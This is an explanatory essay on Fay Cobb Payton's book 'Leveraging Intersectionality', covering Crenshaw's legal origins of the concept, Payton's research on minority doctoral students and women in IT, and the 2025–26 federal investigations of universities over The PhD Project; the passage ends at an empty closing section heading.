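# Fay Cobb Payton's "Leveraging Intersectionality: Seeing and Not Seeing"

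## The book and its argument

*Leveraging Intersectionality: Seeing and Not Seeing* is an anthology by Fay Cobb Payton, an American professor of information systems, the field that studies how organisations use computing. Richer Press published it as a 282-page paperback on 14 August 2014. The book argues that efforts to bring more people into science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) should look at race, gender and other identities in combination. This draws on intersectionality, the name the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw gave in 1989 to the idea that race, gender and other categories combine to produce experiences that none of them explains alone. "Leveraging intersectionality", or LI, is Payton's phrase for using that idea to examine and change how organisations include people.

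According to the publisher's description, reproduced by SureShot Books, all the papers and articles in the book first appeared in peer-reviewed publications. Payton joined them with what she calls "Points of LI Exploration" and "Points of LI Action". Johnnella E. Butler, then provost of Spelman College, a historically Black women's college in Atlanta, wrote the foreword. The description doesn't name the reprinted papers or list the chapters. Apart from the book itself, the evidence for its argument comes from that description, Payton's interviews and her published research.

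Richer Press, which published the collection, pitched it at people "who are not students of the topic". The press describes itself as a specialty trade house devoted to personal growth and professional achievement, and it takes on a limited number of titles a year. The bookseller's categories for the book range from higher-education administration to New Thought. Journal referees had vetted the older papers, but no academic press published the new text around them.

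Payton came to the subject from engineering. As a high-school student in Georgia, she interned at a national laboratory, writing code to analyse measurements of workers' exposure to hazards, as she recalled in ETHW's *Oral-History:Fay Cobb Payton* (2020), an interview with the social scientist Roli Varma for a wiki on the history of engineering. She trained as an industrial and systems engineer and worked at IBM before her doctorate. blackcomputeHER's *Fay Cobb Payton* lists degrees from Georgia Tech, Clark Atlanta University and Case Western Reserve University. She was an associate professor at North Carolina State University when the book came out, later became a full professor there, and is now emerita. In between, she was a program director at the US National Science Foundation. She now directs the Institute for Data, Research and Innovation Science at Rutgers University–Newark, where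 she is also a tenured professor of mathematics and computer science and an adviser to the chancellor, according to Rutgers IDRIS's *Fay Cobb Payton, Ph.D*.

### The General Motors case

Crenshaw (1989) worked out the idea in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* by examining three cases in which Black women had sued employers under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work. In the best known, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, five Black women sued the company over a round of layoffs. Its agreement with the union required it to lay off the newest workers first. By Crenshaw's account of the evidence, General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job when a recession came. The seniority rule mentioned neither race nor sex, but it hurt Black women because the company had kept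 them from building up seniority.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc*, the district judge, Wangelin (1976), considered the sex and race claims separately. General Motors had employed women for years before 1964, so he saw no past sex discrimination for the seniority rule to carry forward. Those women were white. He then dismissed the race complaint and recommended that the plaintiffs join another suit that accused the company of race discrimination. They replied that theirs was not purely a race claim. He also refused to let them combine the two claims, because he thought that would give them a "super-remedy" Congress had not intended and would invite new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". He gave judgment for General Motors.

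The court had treated white women as representative of all women, and the race claim could be brought only in a suit about Black workers in general. Crenshaw concluded that on this reasoning the law protected Black women only as far as their experience matched that of white women or Black men. She also knew of no court that had rejected a white man's claim of reverse discrimination for combining race and sex, although his claim combines them too. He cannot say that the employer disfavours white people, because it treats white women well, or that it disfavours men, because it treats Black men well.

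The simple mathematics that worried the judge explains why two separate counts can miss a group altogether. Suppose a plant employs 1,000 people: 700 white men, 150 Black men, 150 white women and no Black women. Its reports would show that 15 per cent of workers are women and 15 per cent are Black. Suppose a second plant employs 722 white men, 128 Black men, 128 white women and 22 Black women, which is about the number of Black women expected if race and sex were unrelated there. Its reports would show the same percentages. The totals for "women" and "Black workers" do not determine how many people are both, so a plant can find that number only by counting them.

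Real figures show the same pattern. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, another of Crenshaw's three cases, a Black woman alleged that her employer discriminated in promotions to supervisory jobs and the upper grades of craft work. Crenshaw gives the make-up of the top five labour grades.

| Share of the top five labour grades | 1976 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 0% | 1.8% |
| All Black employees | 3.3% | 8% |
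| White women | 0% | 1.4% |
| Black men | 3.3% | 8% |
| Black women | 0% | 0% |

All of the gain among Black employees went to men, and Black women had no part in the gain among women either. The first two rows alone don't show this, because they give only the overall figures, with slow progress for women and faster progress for Black employees.

*Moore* also showed a drawback of counting Black women separately. The appeals court would not let Moore represent all the women at the company, because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman and not simply as a woman. She was left with statistics on Black women alone, which the court narrowed to those qualified for the jobs. It found that she had not shown there were any. Even on her preferred comparison, it said, two more promotions would have brought Black women up to their expected share of supervisors, and it refused to infer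 discrimination from a gap of two people. Counting Black women separately made visible a group that the broader count had hidden, but the group was too small to prove discrimination. Crenshaw's answer was to let Black women use both kinds of evidence and represent the wider classes as well. Anyone who studies Black women in computing faces the same problem, because a department may have one or none.

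The women in the General Motors case lost their challenge to the layoffs again on appeal in 1977, but for a different reason. The Supreme Court had just held that Title VII protects genuine seniority systems even when they prolong the effects of discrimination from before the Act. Crenshaw noted that other courts, including a federal appeals court in 1980, had accepted discrimination claims that Black women brought as Black women. EEOC's *Section 15* (2006), part of the compliance manual of the federal agency that enforces Title VII, has a section headed "Intersectional Discrimination". According to the law firm Littler's summary of that guidance, an employer can break the law in how it treats Black women even if there is no sign of bias against white women or Black men.

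### Payton's version

In NC State's *Intersectionality*, an interview that her university published soon after the book, Payton explained how she uses the idea. She credited Crenshaw and said she had borrowed the concept because very little work on inclusion in STEM had taken an intersectional view. The identities she considers relevant include gender, race, age, religion and any other marker that people recognise in themselves. These affect experience both through how other people see a person and through that person's view of themselves, which shapes what they take away from what happens to them.

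A story Payton told Varma in 2020, which may or may not be in the book, illustrates the second route. As a doctoral student, she got into a lift and pressed the button for her department's floor, the sixth. Several other Black people in the lift were going to a different floor. A professor laughed and told her she had pressed the wrong button. Payton concluded that people in the building had fixed perceptions "about who participates in what discipline".

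The episode fits the book's subtitle because the professor saw a Black woman but not a doctoral student in the department. An enrolment table would have counted her as a recruitment success without recording the remark in the lift. The story is weaker as evidence for intersectionality. The professor seems to have gone by the race of the other passengers, and a Black man with the same destination might have heard the same joke. Other parts of the ETHW interview bear more directly on the combination of race and gender. Payton called her time at university as a woman of colour isolating, and said she had seen no Black, Hispanic or Native American women there. She also said that women in computing have to be almost exceptional where men can be mediocre, and that women of colour have to be something beyond exceptional.

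In 2014 Payton said that "the seen and the not seen" is "not all physical attributes" and could include diversity of thought and of leadership. The phrase also suits her technical work. She told Varma that in her research on health data she had always asked what a data set reveals about a problem and what it leaves out. She traced the habit to a systems engineer on her doctoral committee who asked her how far her findings would generalise, and said she had kept asking that question since.

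Payton's research had looked at African, Hispanic and Native Americans and at women, all underrepresented in STEM, meaning that their share of the field is below their share of the population. Asked who is excluded and from what, she talked less about admissions than about retention, which is keeping people after an organisation has recruited them, and the climb to leadership. Problems at these later stages are easy to miss in a headline figure. A company can hire from an underrepresented group every year and still have few of its members after a decade, and none in charge, if they keep leaving.

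She then gave two reasons why organisations should care, starting with talent. She argued that excluded people bring approaches to problems and creativity that feed innovation, and that a country weakens its workforce by shutting them out. She said research supported the point about competitiveness but named none of it in the interview.

The second and more interesting reason is knowledge of context. Payton agreed with her interviewer that a group which leaves people out may fail to understand the problems it is trying to solve. She had read about technologies that residents of particular neighbourhoods did not use as intended because the designers did not understand the place. She gave no names or details, so the example is hard to check, but the mechanism is plausible. It also leads to a practical suggestion for teaching, which is to give young people a coding problem from their own neighbourhood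 so that they can use what they already know.

### Justice and the business case

Payton has moved some way from Crenshaw's 1989 article, which was about courts and employers, and about how feminist and antiracist politics had each overlooked Black women. Payton's 2014 interview is about identity markers that everyone has, variety in thinking, and what organisations stand to gain. The publisher goes further in the same direction, promising "clearly positive and productive ways" in which leveraging intersectionality can benefit everyone.

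Scholars of intersectionality had begun to worry about this kind of shift before the book appeared. Cho, Crenshaw and McCall (2013), in *Toward a Field of Intersectionality Studies*, insisted that the early legal work was part of a more radical criticism of how law describes power, not only a request to include more kinds of people under existing rules. The sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge, in *Intersectionality Revisited*, a chapter of their book on the subject, argue that the idea has owed its originality to the link between inquiry and political action, and they stress its ties to social justice movements at a time when universities have absorbed it. A scholarly reference essay, Keywords' *Intersectionality*, finds the term in "the neologisms of diversity and inclusion offices at universities and corporations alike". None of these writers was criticizing Payton, but "LI",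 with its initials and action points, is close to the sort of coinage the Keywords essay describes.

Managers who adopt the idea could create two problems. "Diversity of thought" is so broad that a board of white men with degrees in different subjects could claim to have it. A business case also makes inclusion depend on results, so if a firm found that a uniform team did just as well, the argument would give it no reason to change. The women who sued General Motors said the company had wronged them, and their claim did not depend on whether having them on the assembly line would improve its cars or profits.

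Payton has a fair answer to the first worry. In the NC State interview she said that diversity of thought is hard to reach when everyone at the table is white and male. On her account, an organisation gets varied thinking by changing who is in the room, so it cannot offer varied thinking as a substitute for that change. By focusing on retention and leadership, she also places the fault in how organisations treat people once they have joined. She was blunter in 2020, when she told Varma that it is not enough to "fix" Black women or ask them to be resilient in environments that are often toxic, and that universities, companies and government bodies need to reassess their own climates. That is a structural argument, but she made it six years after the book, so it cannot show how firmly the book argued the same point.

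Cho and colleagues offer a more general defence, though they also supply part of the criticism. They describe intersectionality as a "gathering place for open-ended investigations" of overlapping inequalities, and think what people do with it answers most of the questions about what it is. On that view, a corporate diversity plan can properly use the idea. The plan has to change something, though, such as which groups the organisation counts together, whom it promotes, or what it does when people leave.

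The second worry is harder to dismiss. In 2014 Payton presented exclusion mainly as a workforce issue, and she spent more of the interview on lost talent than on unfair treatment. This was probably a good way to persuade the executives and deans she hoped to reach, and it doesn't rule out an argument from justice. But it commits her to claims about who leaves STEM, why they leave and what organisations lose when they go, and evidence could overturn those claims. Her own earlier research also did not always combine the categories as she recommended in 2014. The 2005 study of doctoral students, for example, treated race and ethnic culture together but left out gender.

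## The research that preceded the book, 1999 to 2014

No source confirms which of Payton's papers the book reprints. The PhD Project, a US network that recruits and mentors business doctoral students from underrepresented groups, comes closest in its *Hall of Fame* (2017), which describes the book as a collection of her research on STEM education and on people's experiences in universities and companies. Her published work on those subjects between 1999 and 2014 is still the best guide to the evidence behind her argument.

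Research on who studies or works in computing was a small part of what Payton wrote from 1999 to 2014. CSAuthors, an online index of computing papers, lists 25 items by her from those years, and only six have titles on that subject. Most of the others deal with health information and privacy. The index is incomplete and omits a 1999 paper that Payton wrote with Cynthia Jackson about the obstacles facing doctoral students in information systems (IS). The PhD Project describes that paper as one of the first peer-reviewed studies of its network. Payton had first worked with The PhD Project in 1994, while she was a doctoral student herself, and in 1996 she sat on the founding committee of its association for IS doctoral students.

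### Doctoral students in The PhD Project

*A Re-Examination of Racioethnic Imbalance of IS Doctorates* (Payton, White and Mbarika, 2005) gives the fullest account of this work. It starts from a labour shortage in 2001–02, when more than 14 per cent of posts for IS faculty with doctorates were vacant at business schools belonging to the accrediting body AACSB. None of the six recommendations in an earlier analysis of the shortage mentioned recruiting or keeping minority doctoral students. Payton and her co-authors thought the field was overlooking people it badly needed.

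African, Hispanic and Native Americans made up 3.2, 1.2 and 0.3 per cent of full-time business faculty, or 4.7 per cent together. This doesn't quite agree with another figure in the article, cited from the 1999 study, of less than 3 per cent of all business faculty for the same three groups. Both figures are very low, given that African Americans alone were 12 per cent of the US population.

The article draws on six years of mentoring in the student association and on the association's records of who left. The authors identified three problems from this experience. One was a lack of mentors. Students wanted guidance from minority professors, preferably tenured ones who understood departmental politics, but very few such professors existed.

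Universities also recruited minority faculty without doing enough to keep them. The authors believed most of these appointments were made on merit, but said some universities were responding to accreditors, court orders or funding rules and tended to lose interest once the new professor arrived. The professor then got little mentoring and a lot of committee work, because committees wanted a minority "face".

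Mentoring could also damage the mentor's own career. It took time from research and publishing, and universities counted it as service, which counts for little in tenure decisions. If a handful of minority professors do most of the mentoring and some of them miss tenure as a result, the next group of students will have even fewer mentors. The authors had been mentors while untenured, so they could describe this problem from experience, but they did not estimate how many careers it had harmed.

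### The dropout comparison

The article's main quantitative evidence for mentoring is the association's dropout rate. Between 1996 and 2001, nine of its 72 students withdrew from their doctoral programmes. Payton and colleagues put this at less than 3 per cent a year and compare it with an annual rate of 25 per cent for all business doctoral students.

Some of the nine left for personal or medical reasons. Six mentioned missed milestones, such as failing qualifying exams more than once, and economic considerations, such as starting a business or staying in a corporate job. The article groups these reasons together, so it isn't clear how many left because they were failing and how many because they had something better to do. One man with a rewarding corporate job called the doctorate "a type of servitude which I do not need in my life". The students who left had attended the association's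 conferences and found mentors, so mentoring had not been enough to keep them in their programs.

Nine of the 72 students withdrew, or 12.5 per cent. Dividing by six years gives about 2.1 per cent a year, but this assumes that all 72 were enrolled throughout. A student who started in 2000 had only two years to drop out, and one who graduated in 1998 could not drop out afterwards. Dividing the nine withdrawals by the total years students spent enrolled is better, and gives a higher rate if they were enrolled for less than six years on average.

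| Average time enrolled, 1996–2001 | Total student-years | Withdrawals per year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 432 | 2.1% |
| 4 years | 288 | 3.1% |
| 3.5 years | 252 | 3.6% |
| 3 years | 216 | 4.2% |
| 2 years | 144 | 6.3% |

If 12 students had joined at the start of each year and all had stayed until the end of 2001, they would have been enrolled for an average of three and a half years. For the annual rate to fall below 3 per cent, the average must have been more than four of the six years. The article doesn't give enrolment dates, so its figure could be right, but it is probably somewhat too low.

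Even the highest rate in the table is far below 25 per cent, so the comparison depends mostly on whether that benchmark is sound. Payton and colleagues took it from a 2001 article by Roach in the magazine *Black Issues in Higher Education* and don't explain how Roach arrived at it, so readers shouldn't rely on it much. It is hard to believe as an annual rate, because if a quarter of students left every year, fewer than a third of an entering class would remain after four years. It would make more sense as the share of students who leave at any point before finishing. In that case the right comparison is 25 per cent against 12.5 per cent, and the advantage of the mentored students shrinks from about tenfold to twofold. It would shrink again if any students still enrolled in 2001 left later.

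Even a better benchmark wouldn't show that mentoring kept people enrolled. Students chose to join the association and attend its meetings, so they may already have been more committed or better connected than other doctoral students. Those who quit their programs in the first few months may have left before joining, and so not been counted. The benchmark also covers every field of business, and IS students may differ from the rest. To isolate the effect of mentoring, a researcher would need to compare members with similar IS students who wanted to join but couldn't.

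The authors disclosed that they were current and past mentors in the programme, and said that the article reflected only their own experience. Mentoring gave them access to students who might not have confided in an outsider, and a reason to hope that the programme worked.

The nine who withdrew were five Hispanic students, three African American students and one Native American student. The article doesn't give the number of students from each group among the 72, so readers can't tell whether Hispanic students left at a higher rate or were simply more numerous. The authors recorded withdrawals by "racioethnicity", their term covering cultural affiliation and visible racial features, and gave no breakdown by gender. The published figures would therefore be the same whether or not all three African American students who left were women.

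### Gender enters the research

By the time the doctoral study appeared, Payton was already working on a project centered on gender. In July 2004 she and three colleagues questioned 63 students, 32 women and 31 men, who were taking a degree that combined computing with business at Strathmore University in Nairobi. *IT Education and Workforce Participation* (Mbarika, Payton and colleagues, 2006), which *The Information Society* published in January 2007, reported the women's answers. *Gendered Perspectives on the Digital Divide, IT Education, and Workforce Participation* (Kvasny, Payton and colleagues, 2008) added the men's. A conference paper, *Information technology education and employment for women in Kenya* (Kvasny, Payton and colleagues, 2006), also reported 32 interviews with women. The three publications should probably count as one study, because they seem to be based on the same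 group of students.

The researchers called their method interviewing, but the students wrote their answers anonymously in booklets, so the researchers could not ask follow-up questions. One of the researchers, Atieno Amadi, taught the course all the students were taking. Two of her US colleagues read five booklets at a time, agreed on labels for recurring ideas, and grouped the labels into themes.

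Twenty-three of the 32 women linked their choice of degree to gender equality. One asked why a woman shouldn't do IT if a man could. Thirteen wanted to compete better for jobs, and ten saw IT as a new and exciting field. They complained that the course was too theoretical, and some lost confidence on internships when they discovered how little they could do. Eleven doubted that Kenyan companies were ready to use people who combined technical and management skills.

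The abstract also lists gender discrimination by employers among the "significant structural barriers" that the women perceived, but only two of the 32 raised it. The abstract of the 2008 article makes a stronger claim, that women were "particularly concerned" about discrimination at work, although its findings again mention two women. The students had answered a general question about obstacles, so it matters that two of them brought up discrimination unprompted, but that doesn't justify presenting their worry as typical of the class.

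Including men let the researchers compare the sexes. Men and women both expected IT to lead to good jobs and worried about their lack of practical experience. Only the women consistently cited gender equity and starting a business as motives. Men considered emigrating, while women tended to think about self-employment in Kenya, which Kvasny and colleagues interpreted as a way around biased employers. They concluded that social structures, not innate differences between the sexes, explained these views. They may well be right, but written answers from one class can't show which explanation is correct.

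The Kenya project is less informative about how gender combines with race. Only one of the women mentioned race explicitly, which surprised the US researchers enough that they went back to Amadi to ask about racial and gender identity in Kenya. Students repeatedly brought up the division between town and country instead. Researchers who apply intersectionality outside the United States may therefore find that different categories matter most. The project had little chance to study the rural side of that division because, as Mbarika and colleagues acknowledged, they had talked to an urban elite in a country where more than 70 per cent of people lived in rural areas.

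Payton studied race and gender together in her work on health. In *Online HIV prevention information*, Payton, Kvasny and Kiwanuka-Tondo (2014) asked what Black college women thought of websites about HIV. Official estimates put the rate of new HIV infections among Black women in the US at more than 15 times the rate among white women. The article argues that racial discrimination and unequal power in sexual relationships can combine to create barriers to health information that are particular to Black women. *Internet Research* published it on 29 July, sixteen days before the book came out.

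The researchers showed three focus groups the website of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency. The article gives the number of participants as 45 in one place and 40 in another, but the groups of 6, 21 and 14 add up to 41. The women were aged 18 to 24, and 25 of them were studying STEM subjects.

The women generally trusted government sites but found them dull or hard to use. They preferred short pages in plain language and wanted to hear from women like themselves. Some expected pastors, doctors or relatives to judge them for asking about HIV. One woman said that if a site showed prostitutes or drug addicts, she would conclude that it wasn't about her and that she had nothing to worry about. Such images could therefore put her off even if the site was full of Black women.

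That comment is a checkable example of Payton's point about knowledge of context, which she didn't give in her NC State interview. The study provides less evidence about what is distinctive to Black women, because it included no white women or Black men. Many students of any background would like shorter pages and less jargon. The format may also have kept some people quiet. In a session of 60 to 90 minutes, a group of 21 has three or four minutes per person, and one participant said she would hold back on this subject even among people she could relate to. Payton and colleagues described their sample as small and limited to one region. They also didn't report the STEM students' answers separately, so the study is evidence about information design and not about careers in computing.

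### How much intersectional work existed

In 2014 Payton said that very little work on inclusion in STEM had taken an intersectional view, though her collaborator Lynette Kvasny had been doing such work for more than a decade. Kvasny, who worked with Payton on both the Kenya and the HIV research, had interviewed African American women on a 14-week computer course in Atlanta in 2001. *Triple jeopardy* (Kvasny, 2003) drew on those interviews to examine race, gender and class among women in technology. It appeared in the same conference proceedings as a paper by Payton on mentoring minority doctoral students. According to *Minority women see advancement through information technology*, in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, Kvasny found that poor women had higher hopes of IT as a way to get ahead than middle-class and professional women did. Counting them all simply as Black women would have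 hidden this class difference.

Kvasny, Trauth and Morgan (2009), in *Power relations in IT education and work*, then examined how gender, race and class together shape the experience of Black women who study or work in IT in the US. Their study disproves any claim that nobody had tried to do this. But they had much the same complaint as Payton, writing that research on women in IT usually treated women as all alike and that Black women were "largely absent" from it.

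Two more papers followed in 2012, both by Trauth, Cain and colleagues, including Kvasny. *Understanding underrepresentation in IT through intersectionality* examined which IT skills African American students considered feminine. The women named almost the same skills as the study's participants overall, while the men named none. *Embracing intersectionality in gender and IT career choice research* compared students by gender and ethnicity together. White women and minority men were the most inclined to see IT skills as masculine, and white men and minority women the least.

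Payton's remark is accurate, at least for IT, if "very little" means a few papers by an overlapping group of researchers. These papers don't show what scholars had done in physics or biology. She could have strengthened her case by citing them, because the last of the four results is a better argument for combining categories than anything in her own research from these years.

Suppose four equal-sized groups of students judge whether ten IT skills are masculine. White women and minority men each call eight of the skills masculine, while white men and minority women each call four masculine. The average is then six for women, men, white students and minority students. Comparing the students only by gender or only by race would show no difference and would miss the four-skill gap. These numbers are invented, but Trauth and colleagues reported this pattern.

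Minority women and white men were close together on this question, which also counts against the idea that the effects of being a woman and of belonging to a minority simply add up. If they did, the two groups would have been at opposite extremes. The finding concerns what students think about skills, though, and does not show that those beliefs affect who goes into IT or who stays.

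## The advice to universities and companies, and what became of it

Payton's most detailed advice is about race. It dates from 2005, nine years before the book, and she and colleagues wrote it for IS departments, business schools and doctoral students. She gave companies little advice until 2014, and what she gave them then was general.

### The 2005 recommendations

| Recommendation | Problem it addresses | Whom it is meant to help |
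|---|---|---|
| Appoint faculty "champions" to recruit and mentor doctoral students | Departments praise diversity in mission statements but do little about it | Minority students |
| Look beyond GMAT and GRE scores in admissions | Committees overlook good academic records, and the tests discourage people from applying | All applicants |
| Distribute graduate assistantships fairly | Many students can't afford graduate study | All students |
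| Give mentors lighter teaching or committee loads | Mentoring takes time from research and counts for little towards tenure | Faculty who mentor minority students |
| Work with outside networks such as The PhD Project | Departments know few potential minority students or mentors | Minority students |
| Find a mentor within two semesters | Busy professors may not make the first approach | Minority students |

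The champions would look for promising students in their own departments and at nearby universities, including historically Black, Hispanic-serving and tribal colleges. They would help those students with departmental politics, their first job search and their early years as professors. The authors stressed that champions need not come from minority groups. Otherwise the plan would have given more work to the few minority professors, whose mentoring was already hurting their chances of tenure.

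The proposed reward for champions was weak. Departments were to credit the work as service, but *Leveraging Intersectionality* says service does little for tenure. Lighter teaching loads, more help from graduate assistants and fewer committee assignments are better incentives because they give mentors back time for research.

On admissions, the authors noted that researchers disagree about how well test scores predict success in graduate school. They didn't say how much weight to give the scores, so a committee following their advice would still have to decide that.

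Money remains a problem. According to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Vast Racial Differences in the Financing of Doctoral Education* (2026), 26.4 per cent of African Americans who earned doctorates in 2025 had no education-related debt, compared with 55.5 per cent of white graduates. Differences in family wealth could produce much of that gap even if every department shared out its assistantships fairly, so a department would have to check its own records to find out whether it shares them fairly.

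The advice to students has aged less well. Payton and colleagues discouraged a "self-exclusionary" attitude, meaning keeping apart from non-minority students and faculty for fear of discrimination. This is in tension with Payton's remark in 2020 that it is not enough to "fix" Black women, though most of the 2005 list consists of changes for departments to make.

None of the recommendations mentions gender. One was that every business school should have a committee to monitor minority issues, but such a committee could have done its job without counting Black women.

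### What an intersectional plan would count

In 2014 Payton told NC State that she hoped universities would "begin to think intersectionally" about how they manage diversity, and that companies would rethink the programmes they use to attract creative talent. The call to think intersectionally is the only recommendation from either year that explicitly combines categories. Her suggestion to teach coding through problems from learners' neighbourhoods is based on place and background, and a teacher could follow it without thinking about race and gender together. The book's "Points of LI Action" may be more specific, but neither the publisher's description nor the interview quotes any.

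Michigan State University's *Intersectionality for Organizational Leadership*, a training video, suggests that organisations audit their policies for effects on groups defined by more than one trait, such as Asian women or Black men, and record their data by the same groups. The invented figures below show how that might work in a department of 50 staff, all of them Black or white to keep the arithmetic simple.

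| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 10 | 15 |
| All Black staff | 4 | 7 |
| White women | 10 | 15 |
| Black men | 4 | 7 |
| Black women | 0 | 0 |

The share of women rises from 20 to 30 per cent and the share of Black staff from 8 to 14 per cent, so a report with only those two figures would look like good news. The combined count shows that there are no Black women, but not why. Perhaps none applied. Perhaps 12 applied and the department interviewed none of them, or it hired two and both left before the fifth year's count. In the first case the department should recruit more widely, in the second it should review how it selects people for interview, and in the third it should find out why the women left. It therefore needs to count applications, interviews, offers, promotions and departures by race and gender together.

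A policy audit could find problems that even those counts would not show. Suppose the department now hires a Black woman to replace a white man, which brings it to 16 women and eight Black staff. It wants at least one woman and at least one Black member on each of its 16 committees, and it fills the two kinds of seat separately. If it spreads the work evenly, each woman takes one of the women's seats and each Black staff member takes two of the seats for Black members. The new colleague belongs to both groups, so she gets three seats, while a white woman gets one and a Black man gets two.

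The 2005 article warned about this kind of committee work, but only for minority faculty in general. The department could fix the problem by limiting how many committees anyone sits on. Because the limit would apply to everyone, the department could use racial data to find the problem without treating anyone differently by race.

### The evidence on mentoring

The PhD Project is the best-documented test of the 2005 advice. According to its *Media Guidance*, a set of talking points for members, they have earned more than 1,500 doctorates since 1994. In 2024, 30 members finished and 40 new doctoral students joined. The network reports that 90 per cent of its members complete their doctorates, against a national average of 70 per cent, but doesn't explain how it calculated either figure.

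The national figure also suggests that the 25 per cent dropout rate in the 2005 article was a total, not an annual rate. According to the network's current figures, students outside it are about three times as likely to drop out as its members.

It is unclear how much of that difference comes from mentoring. Many members first come to the network's annual conference, and doctoral programme directors review applications to attend. The criteria include education, a desire to teach and, despite the advice of 2005, standardised test scores. Only 10 to 15 per cent of those who attend start a doctorate within two or three years. New members in 2024 were 35 years old on average, with five years of corporate experience. People who give up a salary after that much thought may be unusually determined to finish, although they may also have families and mortgages that make finishing harder.

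If the whole gap were due to the network, the 40 students who joined in 2024 would earn 36 doctorates instead of 28. Eight extra graduates a year would be worthwhile in a field with so few minority professors. The network may also persuade people to start a doctorate who would never have considered one, which completion rates don't measure. But that effect can't have been large everywhere. A University of Utah spokesperson told the Associated Press, in a report carried by CT Mirror (2026), that only two of the 170 doctoral students its business school had admitted over 14 years were involved through the network.

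The 2005 article also cited a mentoring programme for minority students at Northeastern Illinois University, whose participants had a retention rate 14.7 per cent higher than students without mentors. The participants had chosen to join, so the comparison has the same weakness. If reviewers score applications to the PhD Project's conference, the project could run a better test by following applicants just above and just below the cutoff for an invitation, who should be much alike. It could also report completion rates by race and gender together.

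Business faculties have become somewhat more diverse. The 2005 article put African and Hispanic Americans at 4.4 per cent of full-time business faculty. Scott (2026), in *Scott Statement on Universities Capitulating to the Trump Administration's Illegal Demands*, puts the figure at just under 8 per cent for 2025. The network probably contributed, but other things changed too. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *The Number of African American Doctorates Reaches an All-Time High* (2026) reports a record number of doctorates across all fields in 2025, so the increase was not confined to the subjects the network covers.

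### From *Bakke* to the investigations of 2025

A footnote in the 2005 article told readers to consult their equal-opportunity office before acting on the recommendations. Experts had advised the authors that the Supreme Court's 1978 *Bakke* decision barred minority programmes and funding from excluding any applicant. The decision struck down a medical school's reserved places for minority applicants but let universities treat race as one factor in admissions.

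The same article urged departments to work with The PhD Project, but didn't discuss whether the rule against excluding people also covered a university's outside partners. The PhD Project did not open its programmes to every racial group until 2025, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Thirty-One Universities End Partnership With The Ph.D. Project*. Twenty years after the article, the federal government argued that the rule did cover outside partners.

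In 2023 the Supreme Court went further than *Bakke* and barred colleges from considering race in admissions decisions, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. Following Payton's advice to look beyond test scores should still be lawful under that ruling if a committee judges every applicant by the same wider criteria. On 14 February 2025 the Education Department told universities in a letter that the decision applied well beyond admissions. According to Duke Law's *American Federation of Teachers et al. v. U.S. Department of Education*, the department suggested that many scholarships, outreach programmes and even parts of the curriculum were unlawful.

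The next month the U.S. Department of Education opened investigations of 45 universities for working with The PhD Project. The press release, *Office for Civil Rights Initiates Title VI Investigations*, warned that violations could cost a university its federal funds. On 19 February 2026 the department announced agreements with 31 of the universities. All of them had ended their ties with the network or agreed to do so, and promised to check whether any of their other partners restrict participation by race. The department was still negotiating with the other 14, which included Rutgers, where Payton now works.

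The government's case rests on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in education programmes that receive federal money. The department argued that the network limited eligibility by race, and that universities broke the law by becoming its partners. A white student who was the first in the family to attend college might have needed a mentor as much as any member, but could not join. Linda McMahon, the education secretary, called the agreements a step towards judging people on merit and not skin colour. The legal advice in the 2005 footnote, that minority programmes could not exclude anyone, gives this case some support.

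Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House education committee, argued that the 2023 decision did not address recruitment or outreach, and that an independent organisation had set up the network to help groups with few professors. MIT had paid the network what a spokesperson called "a nominal fee" to send staff to its fairs and conferences, where they answered questions about studying at MIT. Universities could meet more potential applicants this way and still choose among them by their usual criteria, so nobody had to lose a place. Scott also pointed out that federal courts had struck down the guidance the department first used to justify its investigations.

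The two sides disagree about whether a university discriminates when it recruits at an event that someone else has closed to some races. Neither the agreements nor the defeat of the guidance settled that question, and MIT signed without admitting that it had broken any law. In August 2025 a federal judge found that the department's campaign had violated the First Amendment and federal procedural rules, and Education Week's *Trump Admin. Drops Legal Appeal Over Anti-DEI Funding Threat to Schools* (2026) reports that the government dropped its appeal the following January. According to *Black Students and Parents Reach Victory*, from LDF, a civil rights law group involved in a related case, the department agreed in a settlement not to rely on the letter or revive it under another name. Title VI still applies, though, and the agreements over The PhD Project came a month after the appeal ended.

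The network has continued under new rules. It says it opened applications in early 2025 to anyone who shares its vision. Under The PhD Project's *Network of Support*, doctoral students must be US citizens, permanent residents or eligible under the Jay Treaty, which covers Indigenous people from Canada, and must normally be enrolled at an accredited business school. There is no racial condition. The residency rule seems to exclude people with temporary protection under the DACA programme, who were brought to the US as children without legal status. The network had extended membership to them in January 2023 (The PhD Project, 2023). Universities can still join for 2026–27, at $5,000 a year if they grant doctorates and $3,000 if they don't, according to The PhD Project's *Benefits to Universities* (2026).

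### What the later changes mean for the advice

The 2005 article also encouraged departments to seek money for minority scholarships, now among its riskiest suggestions. In September 2026 the Treasury proposed to end the tax exemption of private schools and colleges that help students because of their race. ABC News' *Trump administration pushes to remove tax exemption for private colleges* (2026) reports that the rule names scholarships and, if adopted, would take effect after May 2027. Fair assistantships and lighter workloads for mentors are much safer, because a department can offer them without restricting anything by race.

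Counting people by race and gender together has become harder in some places. In October 2026, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill agreed not to use or analyse racial data in its admissions process, according to Knott (2026), in *UNC Settles With Trump Admin to Resolve Civil Rights Investigations*. Under those terms, its admissions office could hardly track Black women from application to offer. Such counts also carry less legal weight than they did. In July, the Education Department scrapped rules under which statistics could show that a policy had a discriminatory effect, according to Walsh and Sawchuk (2026), in *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*.

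Some colleges have responded by aiming their programmes at students who are poor or the first in their family to attend. Advocates quoted in The EDU Ledger's *When Equity Changes Its Language, Who Gets Left Behind?* (2026) warn that Black students then become harder to track and serve. Income is a useful category, and Kvasny had already found in interviews in Atlanta that poor and middle-class Black women differed in outlook. But a college that records income instead of race can't tell whether its programme reaches any Black women. It could open the programme to everyone and still record race, gender and income together, unless it has signed an agreement that forbids this.

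## Reception and later research, 2014 to 2026

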